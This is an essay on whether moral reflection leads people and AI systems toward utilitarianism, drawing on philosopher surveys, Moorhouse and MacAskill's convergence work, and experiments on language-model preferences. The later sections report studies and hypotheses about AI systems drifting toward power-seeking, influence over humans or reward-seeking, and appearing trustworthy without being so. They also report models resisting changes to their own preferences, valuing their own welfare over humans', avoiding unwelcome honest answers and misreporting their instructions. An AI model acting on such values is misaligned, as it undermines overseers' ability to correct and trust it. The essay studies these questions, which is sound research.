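In a sample of moral philosophers, equal concern for everyone was closely associated with willingness to harm one person to save more. We would expect this if systematic reflection connects values that ordinary people hold separately. Someone who starts from equal concern for everyone may come to accept that it sometimes requires harming one person to save five. But philosophers also learn both ideas together, as parts of utilitarianism. A student who accepts the theory for its impartiality will learn in the same course that it approves of such harm. The association doesn't show that she would have connected the two ideas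 herself, or that most people who reflect will accept either.

The PhilPapers results also show that a philosopher's answer to a trolley problem reveals little about their moral theory. In 2020, 1,101 respondents would divert the trolley and only 532 favored consequentialism, so at least 569 of those who would divert it didn't favor consequentialism. Only 382 would push the man off the footbridge, so at least 150 consequentialists didn't choose to push him. Some of them may think that a rule against such killings has better consequences. Consequentialism still correlated moderately with pushing (0.42), so a philosopher's answer to the footbridge case is some evidence of their theory. Kahane's results suggest that the answer is much weaker evidence of the values of people who have no theory.

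### The order of the cases

If reflection is to be good evidence about morality, its results shouldn't depend on accidents such as which example someone hears first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that they sometimes do, even for experts. Each participant judged two boxcar cases in random order, one about diverting the boxcar and one about pushing someone. The share who rated the two actions the same was 24 percent when diverting came first and 45 percent when pushing came first.

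The order of the cases affected philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. Neither the enforced delay nor familiarity with trolley problems reduced the effect, and it was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had stable opinions. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26 percent to 56 percent when the push or the trapdoor came first. This change was larger than among other philosophers, but the group was small and the difference could be due to chance. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says later studies have confirmed that order affects moral philosophers.

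Wording affected the philosophers too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman described a disaster that would kill hundreds of people and offered a choice between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Of the philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, and 79 percent chose it when the same options were worded in terms of how many would die. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found a similar problem in six studies with 719 participants. The way the researchers asked could change which of two acts people judged more moral.

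These effects don't discredit every judgment equally. On average, people rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 (slightly good) when they saw it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they saw it second. The rating for pushing someone only moved from 5.5 to 5.2 and remained clearly bad. The judgment about pushing is the more stable of the two, and it is the one that utilitarians who hope to explain away common moral judgments would most like to discredit. People who saw the push first and then treated the cases alike usually did so by judging the diversion more harshly, which is the opposite of what a utilitarian would recommend.

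General principles may also be more stable than judgments about cases. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases affected how many philosophers accepted the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect (62 percent in one order and 46 percent in the other). They didn't find this effect in their later study, where the figures were 59 and 62 percent.

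Bourget and Chalmers looked for order effects throughout their survey and found a strong one for the trolley cases. Among philosophers who wouldn't push the man off the footbridge, 84 percent would divert the trolley if they saw that case first, but only 67 percent would if they saw the footbridge case first. But when Bourget and Chalmers compared every pair of questions, they found only one other effect of similar statistical strength, and they suspect that the trolley cases are an exception. Philosophers' answers to trolley problems are therefore weak evidence of where reflection leads, but this order effect doesn't justify dismissing all their moral views.

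### Why haven't philosophers agreed?

A utilitarian could say that the survey results reflect who becomes a philosopher, not how reflection changes people's views. Selection can have large effects. In the 2020 survey, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion who chose between theism and atheism were theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. It is more likely that many of these specialists chose the subject because they already believed in God than that studying the arguments convinced them. People with strong views about rights may similarly choose to study ethics, which would explain why deontology is more popular among specialists. But selection could also work in the other direction, because utilitarianism attracts people who like systematic theories, and they are probably also more likely to become philosophers.

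Teachers and colleagues may also influence philosophers' views. Philosophers at American universities were less likely than others to favor consequentialism, which is hard to explain if everyone simply follows the arguments. But the correlation was only −0.13, so working in the United States accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in philosophers' answers. The survey didn't measure the influence of particular supervisors or departments, which could be much larger.

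The utilitarian's best reply is that philosophers haven't reflected enough. If an ethicist's judgments about trolley cases still depend on which case she saw first, her views aren't yet in reflective equilibrium, so we can't treat them as the end point of her reflection. This is a good reason not to treat the surveys as refuting the convergence claim, but it doesn't support the claim. The reply would be more convincing if people moved towards utilitarianism as they reflected more, but so far neither the specialists nor the philosophers who answered both surveys show this trend. If the utilitarian treats every remaining disagreement as proof of too little reflection, no survey could count against the convergence claim.

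Culture may shape people's moral views more deeply than any teacher does. Haidt's American students were unusual in tolerating offensive acts as long as nobody got hurt. Most of the philosophers in the 2020 survey belong to a similar intellectual culture, and 1,430 of the 1,785 described their tradition as analytic, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking universities. Even if they had all become utilitarians, that might only show what happens when people who already base morality on harm try to make their views systematic. But hedonism is the least popular of the three main theories of well-being among these philosophers, even though a habit of asking who gets hurt should, if anything, favor a theory based on pleasure and pain.

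## Whether different starting points would converge

Even a professional philosopher reflects for only a few decades, with an ordinary human brain, so surveys can't show where people would end up if they had much longer and much better help. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a future in which people have both. They think it's unlikely that most people with power would then converge on the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it, whatever that view is.

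Their standard is demanding because they assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On that assumption, people could agree about nearly everything and still each prefer a future that the others consider almost worthless.

### Walks that start close together

Most people today agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this agreement only slightly reassuring, because such things are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and a preference utilitarian both want people to be healthy, but they would want different things if technology let them pursue their aims directly. The hedonist's ideal life might then be a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences, which a preference utilitarian might not value much.

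Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, whichever way they went. If they each walk 100 miles, a small difference in direction will take them far apart. A 10-degree difference would put them 1.7 metres apart after the short walk and about 17 miles apart after the long one. On this analogy, people agree as much as they do partly because they have hardly started reflecting. Future people may also redesign their own minds, which would let their reflection go in many more directions.

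But the walkers will separate only if nothing pulls them together. Let $x_t$ be how far someone's opinion is from a particular view, to one side or the other, after $t$ steps of reflection. If $k$ is the strength of the pull towards that view and $e_t$ is a random step of typical size 1, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + e_t.$$

With no pull, a person will typically be about 100 units from where they started after 10,000 steps. With a pull of $k = 0.1$, they will typically be about 2.3 units from the view, wherever they started. Even a fairly weak pull therefore matters more than the starting point if reflection goes on for long enough.

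Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that something could lead people with different starting points toward the same moral view. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for its rivals, or having a good experience might incline any being to believe that the experience is good. The second possibility resembles Sinhababu's claim about introspection. If he is right, even very different beings have some tendency to agree that pleasure is good.

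### If there is a moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs if moral realism is true. But a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes might require things that hardly anyone wants to do. "Externalists" about moral judgment think someone can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If they are right, everyone could accept the correct theory and ignore it. "Internalists" think moral beliefs always motivate people to some extent, but that would give people a reason to avoid learning inconvenient truths. Some people may already avoid learning how much they should give to charity for this reason.

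Suppose Ben is buying his partner a birthday present, but suspects that after countless years of reflection he would see no reason to favor his partner over a stranger. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this suspicion would stop many people from buying the present. They expect most people to reject the advice of their more reflective selves if they strongly dislike it.

How much this matters depends on how far the moral truth is from what people already believe. If Ross was right to treat thoughtful people's convictions as the data of ethics, the two are probably fairly close. But impartial hedonic utilitarianism would be strange to almost everyone. Only about one in twenty of Inglis's participants wanted a future of constant artificial pleasure.

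Some people follow a morality they dislike. Carlsmith has friends who are moral realists and mostly total utilitarians. They accept the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast enough population of barely happy beings (lizards, in his example) is better than a utopia, but they say they would choose the utopia if they stopped believing in moral truth. So their agreement with other utilitarians depends on a disputed view about what morality is.

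### Two utilitarians who disagree

If moral realism is false, reflection can't make people's moral views converge by leading them to an independent truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on each person's own attitudes. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. People's preferences already conflict, if only because each person cares more about avoiding their own starvation than other people's. On a more sophisticated version, what matters is what you would prefer after ideal reflection. These preferences might coincide if there were one objectively correct way to reflect, but someone who doubts there are objective moral truths has little reason to believe in that either.

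Without an objectively correct method, people have to settle many questions that neither logic nor the facts can answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these "free parameters". In their example, two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or other physical system produce the most pleasure from the available resources.

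Suppose Ana and Ben are both utilitarians and agree that computers can support conscious minds. They have enough energy to run 100 calm minds or 40 ecstatic ones:

| | Value per mind: Ana | Total: Ana | Value per mind: Ben | Total: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 calm minds | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 40 ecstatic minds | 5 | 200 | 50 | 2,000 |

Ana and Ben both want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, but they can't use that goal to decide what to do until they agree on how to measure the total. Ana thinks Ben's plan would waste 80 percent of the possible value, and Ben thinks hers would waste 95 percent.

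A hedonist can reply that pleasures have felt intensities, so at least one of Ana and Ben must be wrong about how pleasant these minds' experiences are. Then this parameter isn't free, and better evidence could in principle end the disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if anti-realism is true, experiences have no objective quality that shows how valuable they are. But an anti-realist about value could still believe in facts about intensity. Ana and Ben would then have less to disagree about, though they would still need to decide how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain.

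People who aren't already utilitarians have even more to settle, such as whether anything besides welfare matters and how quickly the value of each good diminishes. If two people had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, they would agree on all ten only about 11 percent of the time. This is a serious problem for Moorhouse and MacAskill's narrow target but a smaller one for the convergence claim, which requires Ana and Ben to accept the same theory but not to agree on the best kind of bliss.

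### Free parameters in the method

The more serious difficulty for the convergence claim is that people can also reflect in different ways. They have to decide how much weight to give simplicity, which arguments should persuade them, and how far they are willing to move from their original values. Two people with identical judgments can therefore end up with different theories just because one cares more about simplicity. Someone else may refuse to consider any theory on which she should stop favoring her children.

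To show how people can disagree about which arguments should count, Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no false statements or logical errors. She will think it has taught her something if she reads it, but she may think it brainwashes people if she doesn't. He makes the same point about a machine that produces bliss and regularly convinces its users that time spent in it is the highest good. A hedonist might consider an hour in the machine an essential part of ideal reflection, while Phoebe the physicist might see it as a way of getting addicted.

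A person deciding how to reflect could ask which method her ideal self would choose, but that self is already the product of some method. A process that turned her into someone who cared only about making paperclips could also leave her approving of it. Carlsmith adds that a version of himself who knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and might value something the present Carlsmith couldn't understand. It isn't clear that he should defer to such a being just because it started out as him.

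He thinks these methods might still give the same answers to some questions. Hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly confident that this would be a mistake. But people can all reject brick-eating and still disagree about whether knowledge is good in itself.

### Why would an anti-realist systematize at all?

An anti-realist might not even start the process that is supposed to lead to utilitarianism. Zhao found no good reason to value simplicity so highly if there is no moral truth, and Carlsmith asks why an anti-realist shouldn't just do whatever seems reasonable in each case.

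He discusses three claims that many people find plausible:

1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

These claims can't all be true. Rejecting the second moves someone towards impartiality, while rejecting the third moves them away from it. One of Carlsmith's realist friends takes the problem very seriously but says he wouldn't if he were an anti-realist.

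A similar choice arises over how to add up welfare. Suppose a million people have a welfare of 100 each. Raising them all to 101 and adding 99 million people with lives worth 1 seems to be an improvement, since everyone who already existed benefits and the new lives are worth living. Average welfare would then be 2. If we instead gave everyone 3, welfare would be higher on average and more equal, which seems better still. So 100 million people at 3 are better than a million at 100, and repeating these steps leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. One can avoid it by denying that adding the new people is an improvement, that the more equal population is better, or that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. The blogger Scott Alexander said that he might instead refuse to play "the philosophy game" and keep a world of five billion extremely happy people.

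One objection to following intuition case by case is that a slaveholder could have defended himself in the same way. But Carlsmith points out that anti-realists first have to explain what makes a way of living wrong. He also considers the objection that someone without principles won't know what to do in an unfamiliar situation. He partly agrees, but thinks people usually have some intuition even then and can deal with hard cases when they arise.

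Some anti-realists answer that they simply want their values to be consistent. Nate Soares, for example, says he cares more about his friends than about strangers, but also cares about fairness and about resolving inconsistencies in himself. Carlsmith replies that this makes consistency one value to be weighed against others, whereas moral philosophers treat it as a requirement. Others point out that inconsistent preferences can lose people money. Someone who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York might keep paying to swap her plane ticket for one she prefers, until she has her original ticket back and less money. Carlsmith doesn't think this adequately defends systematic ethics either. Even if it did, any consistent ranking of the three cities would stop her losing money this way.

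Carlsmith thinks systematic ethics is worth doing, but says that under anti-realism, nobody has to choose the lizards if they don't want to. So he can defend the practice without implying that it leads everyone to the same conclusions.

### Coherent people with strange values

Sharon Street argues that reflection could leave someone with almost any values. She imagines an "ideally coherent" Caligula who values torturing people for fun, has consistent values and makes no factual mistakes. On her view, what people have reason to do depends on the values they start with, so this Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people.

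Street also defends the possible rationality of Parfit's man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. The case is harder to describe coherently than it looks. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that if he starts caring at midnight about his pain, he will regret the agonizing operation he arranged the day before, so his earlier and later selves would effectively be in conflict. The strangeness of his preferences on Monday therefore does not show that a fully coherent person could have them.

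Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard deny that there could be a Caligula who reasons perfectly and still aims to make others suffer. They think that valuing anything at all commits an agent to certain moral judgments. If they are right, all agents who reasoned well enough would share those judgments, whether or not moral realism is true. Moral realists usually accept that such a Caligula is possible but say that he is wrong.

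Sinhababu could add that Caligula knows from experience that his own pain is bad, and should infer that his victims' similar pain is bad too. But Caligula might accept the inference and enjoy torturing them anyway. He would then share a moral belief with the utilitarian without sharing her values. His case is a good reason to doubt that all rational agents would converge, unless the Kantians can show that his values are contradictory. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that humans would converge, since hardly anyone starts out with values like his.

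### Reasons for optimism

Humans might converge because they have similar minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are too weak to produce the precise agreement they are looking for. Future technology could produce an astronomical number of experiences, most of which nobody has had yet, so human nature is very unlikely to make everyone choose the same one. This argument is less convincing for broader questions, such as whether pain is bad. Carlsmith notes that some people who worry about AI systems' values now also distrust the values other humans would reach on reflection.

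The spread of liberal values over the last few centuries looks like better evidence of convergence, though Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it may have depended on who won wars and industrialized first, or on the needs of modern economies. Pressure to conform can also look like moral insight. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

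The trend isn't clearly towards utilitarianism either. If American women had kept having at least four children on average, more than a billion people could now be living in the United States, which a total utilitarian might consider much better. Farmers now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, many of them raised on factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900. Oppressed groups won much of the moral progress of recent centuries by campaigning for themselves, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do.

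Many moral disagreements may rest on mistakes about facts. Two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia may just expect different consequences. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that advanced AI could correct many such mistakes, along with errors in reasoning that people recognize once they are pointed out. It might also do moral philosophy better than people can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks even the best human philosophers can barely do philosophy, and compares them to dogs walking on their hind legs. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people who started with different intuitions could still disagree even if they made no mistakes.

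They also doubt that people would take the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might ask an AI how to promote their religion without asking whether it is true. Even a sound argument might not persuade someone who would need a million years to appreciate it, just as it would be hard to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest. These are good reasons to expect people to ignore some of what AI could teach them, but they don't show that reflection would lead people to different moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could eventually simulate billions of long reflections from different starting points. If nearly all of them reached the same theory, that would be strong evidence for convergence, even if many people disliked the result.

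### Trading instead of agreeing

People with different values can still help each other get what they want, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call moral trade. In their example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. If Bob recycles and Annie stops littering, both think the world is better. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values could take the Milky Way while total utilitarians took the other galaxies within reach. Hedonists and people who value wisdom might also build a society whose members were both blissful and wise. Each group could get nearly everything it wanted without changing its mind.

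Trade works less well when both sides want the same resources for different purposes and each considers twice as much to be twice as good. If Ana and Ben split their energy equally between calm and ecstatic minds, Ana gets 600 of a possible 1,000 and Ben gets 1,050 of a possible 2,000. Each might get more from a deal with an environmentalist who only wanted to protect the Earth. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar problem for two people who both value worship but worship different gods. So if everyone became a utilitarian but disagreed about pleasure, trade could be harder than between people whose theories differ more.

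Greater wealth might not make convergence easier. People with enough for themselves could spend the rest on others, but they could also want more galaxies or more happy copies of themselves. Billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that return.

Threats are a worse problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Suppose people use 5 percent of all resources to carry out threats, and each of those percentage points is worth −20 to Bob, while each of the other 95 is worth 1. The total is then 95 − 100 = −5, so he would think an empty universe better. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values may lose most of their resources to people more willing to make threats. Moorhouse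 and MacAskill are not sure that every group would agree to laws that prevented this.

Trade also requires many groups to have some power and the freedom to use it as they wish. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill points out that a majority might ban what a minority values most. Most rich countries, for example, have banned MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider some of the best goods money can buy. He thinks partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a nearly ideal future. Even so, he estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only about 5 to 10 percent of what it could be.

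## What values an AI that systematizes its own would settle on

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how AI systems might systematize their values, as humans do. An AI assistant already has to balance obedience, brevity, kindness and other aims when it answers someone. Ngo expects more advanced systems to start with whatever mixture of values their training rewarded. People approve of some of these values, such as honesty, and approve of others, such as curiosity, only in some contexts. They also reward some by mistake, as when a system learns to appear trustworthy without being trustworthy.

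### How an AI's values could become simpler

Ngo thinks that the tendency of neural network training to produce simple solutions could merge several of an AI's values into one. Developers train a network by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its errors. This method tends to find simple solutions, and developers often strengthen the tendency by penalizing large weights. Researchers usually use the same tendency to explain "grokking", in which a network's score on its training examples stops improving but further training makes it much better at new ones, because simple solutions generalize well.

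An AI might also systematize its values by reasoning. It could work out how to trade off two goals in an unfamiliar situation, and training could then build its conclusion into the weights. It could even deliberately choose new values and try to make training preserve them. If developers rewarded an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it acted, it might come to favor intentions that are quick to describe and justify.

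A commenter on Ngo's post objected that people systematize their values by doing moral philosophy, not through anything like gradient descent. The human examples are therefore little evidence that training alone would systematize an AI's values. The objection is weaker against the idea that an AI would reason its way to simpler values, since language models learn from text that includes a great deal of moral philosophy.

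Ngo also describes several forces that would slow systematization. Gradient descent changes a network gradually, and values stored in its earlier layers may be especially hard to change. Developers may want a system's values to stay stable because that makes it more reliable. Human brains are more limited in size and data than artificial networks, so an AI may have less need to simplify its values. Some training also makes values narrower. If an AI values resources in general but is then trained only in settings where the sole resource is money, it may end up valuing just money. Ngo therefore thinks that AIs may systematize their values much less than humans do.

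He gives these examples of where the process could lead:

| Earlier values | Simpler value that could replace them |
|---|---|
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what humans would have wanted in an idealized setting |
| Curiosity, access to tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Emotional connections with humans, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over humans |
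| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |

None of these is hedonism. Benevolence comes closest to utilitarianism, but a benevolent AI might help others get what they want instead of making them happy. An AI that did what idealized humans would have wanted would become a hedonic utilitarian only if they wanted it to. Reward is a number that developers use in training, so an AI that sought it would be a hedonist only if high reward felt good, and even then it would be pursuing only its own pleasure. Ngo also doubts that this value would last, because it is unclear what "high reward" means once training ends.

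### Do language models have coherent preferences?

An AI can't systematize its values unless it has some. To test whether language models do, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome a utility that best predicted a model's choices. These utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and the largest ranked three outcomes in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) less than 1 percent of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as Harsanyi's axioms require.

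The preferences themselves were not very utilitarian. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives or other goods at stake, the utility of $N$ units usually fitted the curve

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b.$$

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 20 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. To a utilitarian, it is worth a hundredth as much. Suppose 10,000 people are in danger, and a rescuer can either save 100 for certain or take an equal chance of saving one person or all 10,000. Under either plan, everyone is equally likely to be among those saved. Since $\tfrac12(\ln 1 + \ln 10{,}000) = \ln 100$, a model that followed the curve and maximized expected utility would be indifferent. But each person has a 1 percent chance of survival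 under the first plan and just over 50 percent under the second. The gamble is better for everyone, so the model's indifference would violate the Pareto principle.

Larger models also had more similar utilities. This is poor evidence that reflection makes values converge, because nobody had asked the models to reflect, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training text. They also found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. If the models would act on those answers, larger models may be more reluctant to change their values, which would slow any drift towards utilitarianism.

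Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that these preferences are as coherent as they look. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1 percent when it reasoned before answering. Yet when models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time.

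This test is strict, since one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, and the models' choices did generally follow the quality of the versions. The results suggest that models have rough preferences that don't fit together precisely. They also cast doubt on the claim that coherence grows with size, because GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

Reasoning before answering is a brief form of reflection, and it usually helped. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 41 to 59 percent, though GLM-4.5's fell from about 80 to 71. The gains were smallest on subjects that people disagree about. GPT-5.4 improved from 56 to 90 percent on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 percent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training text, and if they are right, brief reflection doesn't remove those contradictions.

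### Do models that reason give more utilitarian answers?

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that an OpenAI model that reasons before answering gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than one that doesn't. They asked whether smarter models are undergoing a "utilitarian turn". *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test on four models from 2024 and early 2025, and varied the wording. The original prompt named the trolley problem and included the question "Should I pull the lever?", while another version described the situation in full. The table shows how often each model endorsed killing one person to save five. The last two models listed reason before answering.

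| Model | Lever, original | Lever, described | Push, original | Push, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o appeared to oppose the utilitarian choice of pulling the lever mainly because it often refused to answer or gave no clear answer. Its refusals seem to be a safety behavior rather than a moral view, since it almost always answered yes when Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was permissible.

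The reasoning models were more likely to choose pushing the man when the prompt described the case. But when Himmelreich asked whether pushing him was permissible, o3 answered yes 9 percent of the time, while GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason first, answered yes 92 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" to pulling the lever when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". With identical wording, GPT-4o's approval of pulling the lever fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days. These results offer only weak support for a shift toward utilitarianism, and they don't cover the newest models.

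Discussion may have a more consistent effect. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds. When a dilemma involved harming someone directly, the groups found the harm more acceptable, and the estimated odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great as for a model alone. Ratings did not change significantly for harm caused indirectly, such as by flipping a switch.

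Kahane's scale measures willingness to harm people for the greater good separately from equal concern for everyone. Discussion made five of the six models significantly more willing to harm. Keshmirian and colleagues also report an overall rise in equal concern, but their estimates for individual models show no significant increases and three significant decreases, so the overall result is hard to trust. They found no overall change in the groups' preference for doing nothing. Groups of Llama 3.3 copies became more favorable to some decisions that no utilitarian would endorse, because those decisions had the worst overall results.

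### Letting models rewrite their own instructions

These experiments involve at most a few rounds of thought. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model is repeatedly told to make its answers more moral, its performance levels off after several rounds, apparently because the instructions activate moral concepts that then stabilize. The paper did not measure which values the model ended up with.

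Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer to testing the convergence claim by letting six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it or declared no more changes were needed. He ran this 54 times, giving the model no goal in a third of the runs, telling it to make itself better in another third, and telling it to make itself happier in the rest.

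When they were given no goal, the models mostly wrote about being helpful, curious and honest. In an average run, 91 percent of the prompts mentioned helpfulness, 67 percent curiosity or exploration, and 63 percent honesty or truth. No model explicitly pursued happiness unless Stroganov told it to.

The models also didn't reduce their values to one. A typical final prompt by Claude Opus 4.5 listed honesty, respect for people's autonomy, curiosity and several other principles, much as Ross might have. When Grok-4 tried to improve itself, it did the opposite of systematizing and kept adding values such as sustainability, privacy and inclusivity. In one run, a 78-word sentence grew into a 212-word list.

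More rounds of rewriting didn't necessarily involve more reflection. GPT-4o rewrote its prompt about a hundred times in one run and described its changes as major advances. When Stroganov later had GPT-4o blindly compare answers from before and after 20 of these changes, it never consistently preferred either version. Claude Opus 4.5 always decided to stop, usually within three versions, and rejected about 72 percent of its drafts.

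Stroganov didn't ask the models to make their values simple or consistent, and he changed only their instructions, not their weights. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would value after long reflection. It does show that current models don't drift towards hedonism just because they are free to rewrite their instructions.

### Do models act on what they say?

Someone who really cares about an outcome should work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models whose choices between outcomes were highly predictable. They asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Blind judges then compared entries for outcomes the model had ranked high with entries for outcomes it had ranked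 low. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have done better work, since their texts won 76.8 percent of comparisons when Zhou and Ackerman explicitly urged them to make an effort. The models might not have believed in the sponsor, but promises to fund something harmful did make their work worse. Developers have probably trained models to avoid such causes. The simplest explanation is that a model's ranking of outcomes can be stable without motivating it.

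*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious tasks and preferred those whose ideal answers resembled what they write when unconstrained. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even if helpful. More capable models held these preferences more strongly and coherently. We can't infer a feeling from a choice, so avoiding tedium doesn't show that an AI is avoiding displeasure. A utilitarian would give an unwelcome answer if it did more good than harm.

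A model's answers may also come from imitation. Its training text contains many arguments for utilitarianism and many discussions of trolley problems, so the model can repeat a utilitarian verdict without reflecting. Himmelreich's data don't show whether a model has a lasting moral disposition or constructs an answer each time. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that models' answers to questionnaires about values and opinions have changed significantly with the language, question order and answer format.

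### What each argument would need from an AI

The argument from simplicity would persuade an AI only if it cared more about having simple values than about keeping its old ones. The AI would also need a concept of pleasure, which a language model can learn from human text. But it would learn about preferences, power and human flourishing from the same text, so simplicity alone wouldn't lead it to choose pleasure. If Queloz is right about ethics, an AI also couldn't rely on coherence to correct its moral beliefs.

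Sinhababu's argument from introspection requires an AI that feels pleasure and pain and can report on them reliably. Stroganov's experiments give reason to doubt such reports. In one happiness run, an early GPT-4o prompt included the statement that as an AI it did not experience emotions in the human sense. By the end, the prompt contained the line "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy." The underlying model didn't change, so at least one of these statements is probably not a reliable report of what it feels. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that its instructions kept using the word "sycophancy", though the word didn't appear in them. A model that misreports its own instructions may also misreport its feelings, if it has any.

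An AI could instead rely on human testimony that pleasure is good. But Sinhababu thinks people's moral beliefs are mostly unreliable. If he is right, an AI that learned hedonism from human writing would have no better evidence for it than for the other values it read about.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's evolutionary argument against egoism works even less well for an AI. Developers reward an AI for sounding benevolent, so training could explain its benevolence as well as it could explain any egoism. An AI that distrusted every value that training could explain would have to distrust its concern for others too. To become impartial, it would probably need to start with some concern for others that it was unwilling to give up, and then find no good reason to limit that concern.

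To use Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, an AI would have to accept the axioms and the Pareto principle, and it would need a separate reason to give everyone equal weight. Larger models have circular preferences less often, a sign that they come closer to satisfying one of the axioms. But Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest that they still violate it often. A model can also satisfy the axiom without accepting it as a requirement.

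The argument from moral uncertainty requires less agreement. An AI would need some credence in theories that rank outcomes by total welfare, a way to compare them with other theories, and a willingness to follow whichever theory has the most at stake. An AI that helped plan the long-term future might make decisions that affect large populations more often than Ana does. It could then act on the total view without believing it, but it would have no more reason than Ana to count only pleasure.

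### What would egoism mean for an AI with copies?

Unlike a human, a model can run as thousands of copies at once, so an egoistic AI would first have to decide what counts as itself. It might care only about the copy having a particular conversation, about every copy with the same weights, or also about later models with similar values.

Suppose one copy of an AI can either keep 10 units of welfare or give another copy 30. An egoistic AI should keep the 10 if it counts only that copy as itself, but give the other copy 30 if it counts all the copies as itself. Parfit's view of identity supports the broader answer in some cases. If an AI is about to split into two copies that will both have its memories and intentions, it is equally connected to each, so it has no obvious reason to care more about one than the other.

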